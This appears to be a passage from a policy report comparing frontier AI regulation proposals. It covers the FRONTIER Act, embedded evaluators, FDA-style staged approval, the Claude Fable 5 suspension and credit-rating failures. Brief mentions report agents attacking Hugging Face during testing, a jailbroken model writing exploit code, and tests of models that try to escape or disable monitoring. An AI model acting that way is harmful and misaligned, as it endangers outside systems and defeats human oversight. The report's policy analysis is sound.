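A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of fact and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. But the developer generally couldn't go to court until there was a final order, except on constitutional grounds. ARI would involve judges much sooner, by having each order lapse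 after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is ambiguous because a risk can be present today even if any harm is years away. A Secretary who read it that way could act against almost any model that posed a catastrophic risk. If courts required the harm itself to be close, the Secretary could not use this power against a developer whose safeguards were plainly inadequate but whose models posed no urgent danger. An IVO could report such a developer every six months while the developer kept releasing models.

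### The bill after the election

In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress. On 19 November his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote on 1 December that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him.

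That would make the bill harder to pass. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* counts the FRONTIER Act among the bipartisan bills that this rule favours. The Act would lose much of that advantage without a Republican author. President Trump could also veto it. Any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in January has to start again. None of the reported changes would remove the distinction between compliance audits and IVO assessments.

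### State law, the accord and embedded evaluators

Illinois already has a frontier AI safety law, SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as closely related to the federal bill. State laws of this kind require developers to publish safety frameworks, which gives outsiders a promise to check the company against. ARI considers these laws a necessary step but objects that they don't guarantee an adequate framework. If ARI is right, a developer could comply fully with SB 315 and still take too few precautions.

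The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar weakness and no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits each signatory to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

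Under the AI accord, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". A filter that stops 90 per cent of dangerous requests meets that test if 90 per cent was the company's target. The accord does require one specific result, which is that controls prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. For most other dangers, each company decides how much control is enough, at least until the signatories agree on the common standards they have promised to discuss.

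Embedded evaluators examine a company much more closely but don't certify it. On 15 October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues. Other outside evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three levels need the company's permission to publish.

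*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) confirmed in November that work with embedded evaluators had begun, and proposed making them one of five elements of a federal law. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company, because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. That is hard to dispute. Six people can still find things that nobody would find from outside, but if they report nothing about some part of the company, that isn't evidence that it is in order.

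A separate METR project illustrates what this kind of access can reveal. From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in the research. Testing a single model could not reveal this acceleration, which affects how quickly every certificate for the company's models will go out of date. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that the project was separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

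METR's readers had to take much of this on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for withholding them from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department read an IVO's full report.

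The embedded team has accepted a shorter list of possible redactions, covering customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. It may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These are good terms, but they come from a voluntary commitment. The evaluators have no agreed standard that Anthropic must meet, so even a long, well-informed report wouldn't amount to a certificate.

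### A careful company with a dangerous model

Even an honest and competent company can release a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in 50 from careful developers is dangerous, compared with one in five from careless developers. A certificate that reliably distinguishes the two kinds of developer is then very informative. But if a company releases ten models in a year under the same certificate, and each has the same independent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is still 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

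Competent organizations can still fail to notice a particular wrong assumption. Boeing and its regulator had, by their own joint account, effective ways of finding and correcting problems, yet they relied on one unrepresentative battery test for the 787.

A certifier could partly meet this objection by testing the company's process instead of reading a description of it. It might give the company's testers 30 models, each with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability. If the testers found all 30, the certifier could say with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than about one in ten such abilities. This is much better evidence than a well-written procedure, although the certifier can only hide abilities that somebody has already thought of. It would still need to assess the most capable models individually.

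### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can reply that it deals with weak frameworks, because IVOs have to judge whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company follows it. An IVO could certainly reject the framework that calls for only two days of testing. It could see without elaborate calculation that two days is too little, or that too many employees can copy the weights.

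Approving a framework is much harder, because the bill requires an IVO to decide whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which testing can't establish when the chance is very small. It also has to estimate the model's benefits, which safety testers have no special training to do, and then weigh benefits such as research and office work against the risk of mass death.

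Suppose a model is worth $50 billion a year to its users and could cause a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. If the IVO only compares the expected benefit with the expected cost, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 5 per cent a year. That is 500,000 times the limit in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, and few people would call a company safe at that level of risk. The bill doesn't prescribe this method, so another IVO could give the catastrophe much more weight and fail the same company, which gives developers a reason to prefer the first IVO.

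The result also depends on what the model is compared with. If customers already have an older model that is nearly as good, the new one may add only $2 billion of benefit a year, which by the same method would justify at most a 0.2 per cent annual chance of catastrophe. The bill refers to the benefits of the model, which suggests counting the full $50 billion. On that reading, an IVO could accept a large extra risk for a small improvement. The standard does not clearly require cheap precautions either. Once the benefits outweigh the risk, a developer could decline to spend $1 million on a filter that would halve the remaining risk. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out slow harms and honest mistakes, so an IVO would compare all of a model's benefits with only some of its dangers.

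ARI would keep this judgment away from private verifiers because it considers adequacy a question of public policy, which a government shouldn't delegate. It treats compliance as a technical finding that a government could delegate. Government examiners would do all the work at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of IVOs today. As one developed, private verifiers would take over part of the compliance work. Two verifiers would examine a developer on each type of risk, and the government would eventually assign one of them. The government would also set minimum standards for frameworks and could never lower them from one review to the next.

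Keeping the decision with government has drawbacks. The agency would need to hire many people whom AI companies also want, and officials may come under political pressure to approve a popular product. But ARI is right that government should decide how large a chance of catastrophe the public ought to accept in return for better software, because a private firm has no authority to make that choice for everyone else. If Congress or a regulator set the limit, and specified which benefits count, an IVO could concentrate on whether the developer stays within it.

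## Staged approval before release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without waiting for anyone's approval. Drug companies in the United States, by contrast, need the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people and again to sell it. Researchers and several heads of AI companies have proposed a similar system for frontier models, in which a regulator could refuse approval at one or more points between training and release.

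### How a drug reaches the market

A company first tests a new compound on animals. It then asks the FDA for permission to begin human trials, and the agency has up to 30 days to review the request. The trials normally run in three phases, each exposing more people than the last.

| Phase | Typical size | What the company wants to learn | Rate of serious harm still possible if nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
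| 1 | 100 people, mostly healthy | Whether the drug is toxic, and at what dose | 3 in 100 |
| 2 | 300 patients | Whether it seems to work, and its common side effects | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3,000 patients | Whether it really works, and its less common side effects | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column gives the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure, which is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. If Phase 1 seriously harms none of its 100 volunteers, the company can expect serious harm to at most about nine of the 300 patients in Phase 2. If Phase 2 also seriously harms nobody, the company can expect serious harm to at most about 30 of the 3,000 patients in Phase 3. A drug that seriously harmed nobody in any phase could still harm 1,000 of the first million patients who buy it, so the company's duties continue after approval.

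After the trials, the company submits its results and manufacturing data, and the FDA weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. A cancer patient may accept side effects that nobody would accept from a headache pill. Once the drug is on sale, the company has to report harmful reactions, and the FDA can demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

The burden of proof is on the company, which has to show the FDA that its drug is safe and effective. Congress first required proof of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, the manufacturer had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance before selling it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that requiring approval before sale motivates companies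 better than a fine, which a rich technology company can budget for. It also argues that much of what scientists know about how drugs work comes from the evidence companies had to produce to get approval.

The FDA's power drops once a drug is on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. A regulator that leaves a question until after approval may therefore never get an answer.

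### Where frontier models don't fit

Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation covers more than release. The regulator can require tests before a company takes any further step, and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. Companies follow the regulator's testing rules because approval depends on the results. A drug company also makes most of its profit from its newest products, so it wants the regulator to trust it when the next one is reviewed.

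Staged approval works well only under certain conditions, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets them yet. One difficulty is defining the product. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA can pool data from thousands of patients who took it. Companies that build on a frontier model may fine-tune it or connect it to different tools, so an incident at one may reveal little about the others. Companies that deploy a model may also lack the expertise and the access to its inner workings to test it as thoroughly as its developer could.

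Drug reviewers also know where to look for most harms. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and decades of research have shown how often that happens and what follows. AI regulators may be able to list a danger without being able to estimate its probability, and there may be other dangers that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of models to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the harshest possible rule because somebody can imagine the end of the world.

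Another problem is that a model can harm people who have never used it. A toxic drug mainly injures the people who take it, so limiting a trial to 100 people limits the damage. With a model, one malicious user among the first 100 might start an epidemic. Early stages therefore protect the public only if the developer chooses the first users carefully and controls what the model can access. Carpenter and Ezell add that when risks can spread, it is more important for countries to agree on minimum rules, since developers could otherwise move their work to wherever the rules are weakest.

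A model can also be dangerous before anyone sells it. A failed drug usually goes unused and few people would want to steal it, but the weights of an unreleased model could be valuable to criminals or a foreign government. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or for operating the data centres where they train and store their models.

Staged approval requires the regulator to know that development and testing are happening. Hospitals, research funders and the FDA's register make drug trials hard to hide, whereas an AI developer can train or test a model in private. Very large training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators could probably notice them. Inspecting the developers would be harder. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no workforce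 close to that size exists for AI.

They don't rule out approval regulation. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove medicines already on sale, and the power to block drugs before sale came only in the 1930s, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Reporting rules and better evaluations could similarly prepare the way for an AI regulator. The FDA has also learned to decide sooner by using surrogate endpoints, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer.

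Performance on laboratory-planning tasks might serve as a surrogate for an AI model's ability to help make a pathogen. Doctors can eventually check a surrogate such as tumour shrinkage by seeing whether those patients live longer, but nobody can check a surrogate for catastrophe in the same way. Learning from experience also takes time, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms might happen first.

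AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style rules suit finished applications much better than the models underneath them, because nobody knows the full range of uses for a general-purpose model. A regulator could set clearer tests for a chatbot that advises diabetics. But the ability to help with a weapon is in the underlying model, and someone who wants that help won't use the diabetes chatbot to get it. For underlying models, AI Now suggests looking instead at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole system.

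### Permission to train

*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme that would begin before training and cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. A federal agency would decide at each stage whether the developer could proceed.

The developer would first apply for permission to train. It would describe the model's design, data and training schedule, and show that its data centres were secure. It would also predict the model's scores at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. The regulator would check the reasoning behind these predictions, because the security and safety measures would depend on them.

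During training, the developer would test saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. If a score fell outside the margin, the developer would have to revise its later predictions. If the revised predictions were much higher, it would need stronger security. The regulator could also stop the training, for example if the model already matched the best in the world only a third of the way through.

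During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements for release and the tests to show that the model met them, much as manufacturers and regulators do for a new aircraft. Agreeing on these before training ended would save months. The developer would then run the tests, and the regulator would repeat a sample of them without saying beforehand which ones. A model that passed would get a deployment card that set out how the developer could offer it.

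The proposal's best idea is to treat a surprising score as a warning in itself. If a model is far more capable than its developer predicted, the developer understands it less well than it thought. The regulator can respond before anyone knows what danger the extra ability brings, so the rule offers some protection against hazards nobody has listed. It works less well if a dangerous skill improves suddenly while overall scores stay close to predictions. The proposal also accepts wide margins of error in predictions for very novel models, where surprises are most likely.

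Under *capability-conditioned certification*, a model has to meet stricter requirements once it crosses a capability threshold. A model that can barely plan an experiment might need only the developer's own tests, while one that plans experiments well might need testing by outside specialists, stronger filters and better protection against theft. Most models would then pass quickly, and the regulator could spend its time on the dangerous ones.

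The weakness is that a single measurement determines how much scrutiny a model gets. If a poor scaffold makes the score too low, testers miss the danger and the stricter requirements don't apply. Developers also have an incentive to score just under the threshold. *Certified Safe* argues that they would still predict honestly, because predicting too high would lead to unnecessary precautions and predicting too low could halt their training. But a low prediction gets a developer into trouble only if the checkpoint tests reveal what the model can do. Developers should therefore have to show that their model stays below the threshold when skilled people try to get the most out of it.

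### One model and four gates

Suppose the company that made version 3.1 wants to train version 5 under a law with four gates. The danger threshold is again 50 per cent on a set of laboratory-planning tasks. The company predicts that version 5 will score 25 per cent halfway through training and 40 per cent at the end, give or take 5 points. Both figures are below the threshold, so the regulator lets the company train it in a data centre that can keep out ordinary criminals.

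Halfway through training, the model scores 38 per cent. The company raises its prediction of the final score to 55 per cent, above the threshold, and the stricter requirements take effect at once. The company stops training for two weeks while it moves the weights to a more secure site. The finished model scores 56 per cent.

| Gate | Who or what is newly exposed | Main evidence | If the regulator refuses |
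|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weights that thieves might want | Predictions and security checks | The company can't start the run |
| Internal use | The company's staff and computer systems | Tests of whether the model tries to escape or disable monitoring | The model stays on an isolated network |
| Trusted customers | Forty vetted hospitals and network operators | Logs of internal use and tests of the filters | Only the company's staff can use it |
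| Public release | Anyone, including attackers | Months of attacks by specialists, and customers' incident reports | Only the trusted customers keep access |

The company must pass the second gate before its engineers may use version 5 to write code. This gate is easy to overlook because nobody outside the company is using the model yet, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face at an even earlier stage, during testing. In the example, 50 employees use the model for three weeks. The company logs everything the model does, and the model cannot change its own safeguards.

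This gate would be hard to enforce. A developer has to run a model to test it, and its engineers may be using a checkpoint before training ends. The law would have to distinguish testing in isolation from giving the model access to the company's code, and the regulator would depend on logs that the company keeps. *Certified Safe* lists secret internal use as one of the enforcement problems.

The trusted customers then use version 5 for six weeks. They may find that it gives wrong doses or deletes files by mistake, but they will learn little about misuse because none of them wants to make a weapon. This stage differs from a Phase 3 drug trial, where the patients are similar to those who will take the drug later, because vetted hospitals don't resemble the attackers who will try the model once it is public. Specialists have to supply the evidence about misuse by attacking the filters.

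Staging does make it easier for a regulator to refuse approval. If the regulator refuses at the last gate, version 5's forty trusted customers can keep using it while the company improves the filters. With only one gate, the regulator would have to choose between allowing release to everybody and keeping the model from everybody.

### Who could say no under the 2026 proposals

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks of the latest models, and that governments were at least a year behind. He wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models as they ground unsafe aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’ AI systems* (2026).

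The framework Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious than the comparison suggests. An independent evaluator would review the developer's own assessment of four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. A government agency could act if the required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offered lawmakers a range of options, and in some of them the agency would have to go to court or couldn't act on its own assessment of the risk.

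The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's framework with a proposal that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which an outside evaluator couldn't block a release. The difference is important, but Anthropic's framework would still let a developer release a model without advance permission, unless the government found a violation and acted on it. An airliner can't carry passengers until the authority has certified it.

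A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October would limit the government further. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion in damage* (2026), which relays a Politico report, the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge. The judge could stop a release only if the model might cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other part of the government could suspend a model.

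A judge would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous. The evidence about a new model is often too weak to show whether it is safe, and the side with the burden of proof then loses. In that case, the FDA's rule keeps the product off the market, while Anthropic's draft could let it go on sale.

In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that AI companies would fund and the US government would back. TechCentral reports that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Independent experts would hold most of the seats on the new body's board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to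 pass them before release in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion. That is fair criticism of the opening phase, which might last a long time because Hassabis set no end date. Thirty days is also short, given that the invented certificate for version 3.1 was based on two months of adversarial testing. Testing that long would have to start well before the body received the model.

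The think tank Third Way wants approval before release to be required immediately. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that every frontier model should face mandatory vetting and that any model that fails shouldn't go on sale. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or a licensed IVO could do the vetting. Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use new models first, and would make decisions temporary and reversible where possible.

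| Proposal | Who decides | What the tests cover | What refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | An agency or a court | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models in use |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, above a set level of harm | The judge stops the release |
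| Hassabis, July | An industry-funded standards body | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and risks from agents | At first nothing binding, later no release in the US |
| Third Way, August | CAISI or an IVO | Whether the model is safe to release | No public release |

Only Third Way's plan and the later phase of Hassabis's clearly meet Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation. Third Way's plan gives the strongest veto. Its test, "is this model safe to release?", is also the vaguest, because it leaves the reviewer to decide how safe is safe enough. The plan would also need a much larger agency. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and asks for at least $100 million a year. The FDA's 2024 budget was $7.2 billion, though that also pays for overseeing food, cosmetics and much else.

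### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The United States tried something close to approval regulation in June 2026, without a law or a published standard. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models. Londoño (2026) notes in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an “FDA For AI”* that the order expressly ruled out a licensing system.

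Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had asked Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The model identified security weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker models from other companies could do the same.

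The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't enforce such a rule and shut both models down worldwide. It restored access about two weeks later, after private negotiations, and Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards. The government never explained publicly what had made the model acceptable. OpenAI also delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

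Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called this an involuntary licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials in charge. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he predicted that officials without a standard would refuse every request to release a model. That proved too pessimistic, since both companies' models were back on the market or newly released by mid-July. But this happened without a public standard, so other developers still couldn't tell what requirements their models would have to meet.

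Ball agrees that the security concerns were serious. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, also opposes formal approval but considers the White House's version worse. The FDA has to act within powers that Congress gave it, decide on technical grounds and give its reasons publicly, and companies can challenge its decisions, whereas Anthropic could only negotiate. Sexton favours mandatory vetting but makes much the same complaint. He suspects that Anthropic's bad relations with the administration affected its treatment, because OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.5 faced no such order.

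None of the three shows that the government was wrong about the danger. Officials may have had classified evidence, and there are good reasons not to publish the details of a working jailbreak. But they could have published the level of cyber ability that would bring restrictions and the strength of safeguards that would lift them. Without such criteria, the public can't judge how much more likely the government was to restore a safe model than a dangerous one. The return of Fable 5 therefore gave its users very little assurance.

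### Approving wrongly and approving late

A regulator can mistakenly approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one that would have done a great deal of good. The victims of a bad approval may be easy to find, but nobody can name the people a delayed product would have helped, and critics of the FDA argue that this makes officials too cautious. An AI regulator might face the opposite pressure if the White House and much of the industry wanted faster releases.

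The best-known evidence about delay comes from the 1962 law that made drug companies prove their products work. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without an obvious gain in quality. His comparison of the years before and after can't fully separate the law's effect from other changes. Easy discoveries may have been running out, and companies had their own reasons for caution after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Sexton, who supports vetting, accepts that FDA approval can take years and sometimes decades. His example is a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

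Other evidence suggests that hurrying approval is dangerous. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer kept asking for more evidence until reports of birth defects arrived from abroad. *Certified Safe* counts 17 American cases, against thousands in other countries. Waiting worked because patients elsewhere were already taking the drug. A frontier developer usually releases a model in many countries at once, so a regulator who waits has no earlier experience abroad to learn from.

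Delay is expensive for AI companies because, as Ball explains, they earn back a large part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. In the example of version 5, the pause and the two trial stages take eleven weeks, although the trusted customers would be paying during six of them. Ball adds that developers learn how to improve their safeguards partly by watching large numbers of people use a model, and that defenders need the best models too. Giving network operators early access, as Sexton proposes, would partly meet the defenders' need.

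Suppose again that a model is worth $50 billion a year to its users, or about $1 billion a week, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An extra week of review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If customers already have a model that is nearly as good, and the new one adds only $2 billion a year, the week costs about $40 million and is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by at least 0.004 percentage points. Evidence about drug delays probably overstates the harm from delaying most models, because a patient with a fatal disease and no other treatment loses much more by waiting than a company that can keep using last year's model.

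The calculation holds only if someone uses the week to learn about the model. Four weeks in a queue delay release as long as four weeks of expert testing, but they don't reduce risk. A law can set a deadline to prevent queues. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to object, and Congress extended this to 180 in 1962. A law with a deadline must also specify what happens if the regulator misses it. An understaffed agency will let dangerous models through if a missed deadline counts as approval, and will hold up safe ones if it counts as refusal.

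If a regulator misses its deadline for approving a release, the better default depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, so a regulator could allow a limited release while the last tests finish. Nobody can recall published weights, so approving them too late usually does less harm than approving them too early, and a missed deadline should count as a refusal.

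## Who pays the certifier: the lesson of credit ratings

Under several of the 2026 proposals, officials would act on what a private evaluator reports. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would have the largest developers retain an IVO, which suggests that each company would choose and pay its own assessor. Credit ratings for mortgage investments worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis. The bank that issued an investment paid for its rating, an arrangement called issuer-pays, and thousands of the top ratings turned out to be wrong.

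### How risky loans got top ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely an investment is to pay what it promises. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) states that, in the past, investments rated AAA, the highest grade, had an expected loss of less than 0.05 per cent, and those rated BBB had an expected loss of less than 1 per cent. Anything rated below BBB is called junk.

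Banks turned risky home loans into AAA investments by pooling them and selling the income in slices. Suppose loans worth $100 million back two slices, and the lower slice absorbs the first $20 million of losses. Buyers of the upper slice lose money only if losses exceed $20 million, so their slice can be much safer than the average loan. Banks then pooled lower slices from many such deals into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and divided its income in the same way.

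This works only if the loans don't all go bad together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported that successful loans in one region were supposed to offset losses in another. Instead, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country. Expecting losses to stay regional was much the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two filters that miss the same requests.

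The agencies also had little evidence about the loans. Default rates on traditional 30-year mortgages were 1 to 2 per cent, but many of the newer loans let borrowers pay only the interest, or even less. Everyone expected more of these to fail, but nobody had the data to say how many more, so the agencies relied on assumptions.

Meanwhile, the three largest agencies doubled their combined revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, mostly by rating complex products of this kind. A bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could take the deal to another, a practice known as ratings shopping. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found suggestive evidence of it. CDO slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe, though those slices may also have differed in other ways.

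Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three AI certifiers each wrongly pass one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that applies to all three and publishes only a favourable result will get a certificate for a dangerous model 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). If the certifiers tend to make the same mistakes, the figure is closer to 10 per cent.

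Investors would normally ignore ratings from an agency they no longer trusted, but the law often prevented this. Some pension funds couldn't hold junk bonds, and a bank's capital requirement depended partly on the ratings of its investments. The law professor Frank Partnoy calls this a "regulatory licence". In his account, an agency sells access to buyers who need a rating to satisfy the law, and that access is valuable whether or not the rating is accurate. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, concluded that such rules pressured the agencies to inflate ratings.

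### The downgrades

On 10 July 2007, Moody's downgraded 399 securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). Two days later, Standard & Poor's (S&P) downgraded 498. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded more than 8,000 securities or warned that it might. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the share of AAA mortgage securities that had been downgraded to junk by February 2010.

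| Year of issue | Subprime loans | Loans with optional low payments | Prime fixed-rate loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 11% | 50% | 3% |
| 2005 | 53% | 76% | 39% |
| 2006 | 93% | 97% | 81% |
| 2007 | 91% | 97% | 92% |

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used Moody's as its case study. The agency gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, when very few companies had that rating. In 2006 it gave AAA ratings to about 30 of these securities every working day, and it eventually downgraded 83 per cent of those it rated AAA that year.

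A security can be downgraded without making a loss. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises research by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who found that total losses on mortgage securities without government backing came to about 6.5 per cent of their pre-crisis value by the end of 2013. AAA subprime securities did well compared with other parts of that market. These findings are good evidence that most AAA securities did not become worthless. But the downgrades still did damage, because investors who weren't allowed to hold junk-rated securities all had to sell at the same time. The Senate investigators thought the mass downgrades did more than any other single event to trigger the crisis.

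### Corruption or honest error

One explanation for the failed ratings is that the agencies gave paying clients the ratings they wanted. An S&P analyst complained that a better rating model could have come out months earlier if staff hadn't had to "massage" the numbers "to preserve market share". Another S&P analyst wrote that a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) probably wouldn't perform, but S&P and Moody's both rated its top slices AAA in April 2007. They downgraded it six months later.

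Emails can be unrepresentative, so statistical evidence is more useful. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own main model supported. The usual reasons for such adjustments explained little of the pattern. The adjustments tended to be largest where the model would have allowed the smallest AAA slice, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

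In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie used an older change in who paid the agencies to isolate the effect of payment. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. In those years S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose to match. The increase was concentrated in bonds where S&P had most to gain, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. These were ordinary corporate bonds, so a lack of experience with new products can't explain the increase.

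The other explanation is that the agencies believed their own ratings. In *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, Weill (2010) told the commission that Moody's had thought in early 2007 that its mortgage securities had enough protection against losses. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* reports that S&P said it, like many others, had failed to foresee the housing downturn. Both companies had an interest in this defence, but the banks' behaviour supports it. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS suffered some of the largest losses because they kept the supposedly safest slices of their own CDOs. A bank that knew the ratings were false would have sold those slices. The ratings for prime loans in the table also support the defence, since they failed even though lenders had long experience with fixed-rate mortgages.

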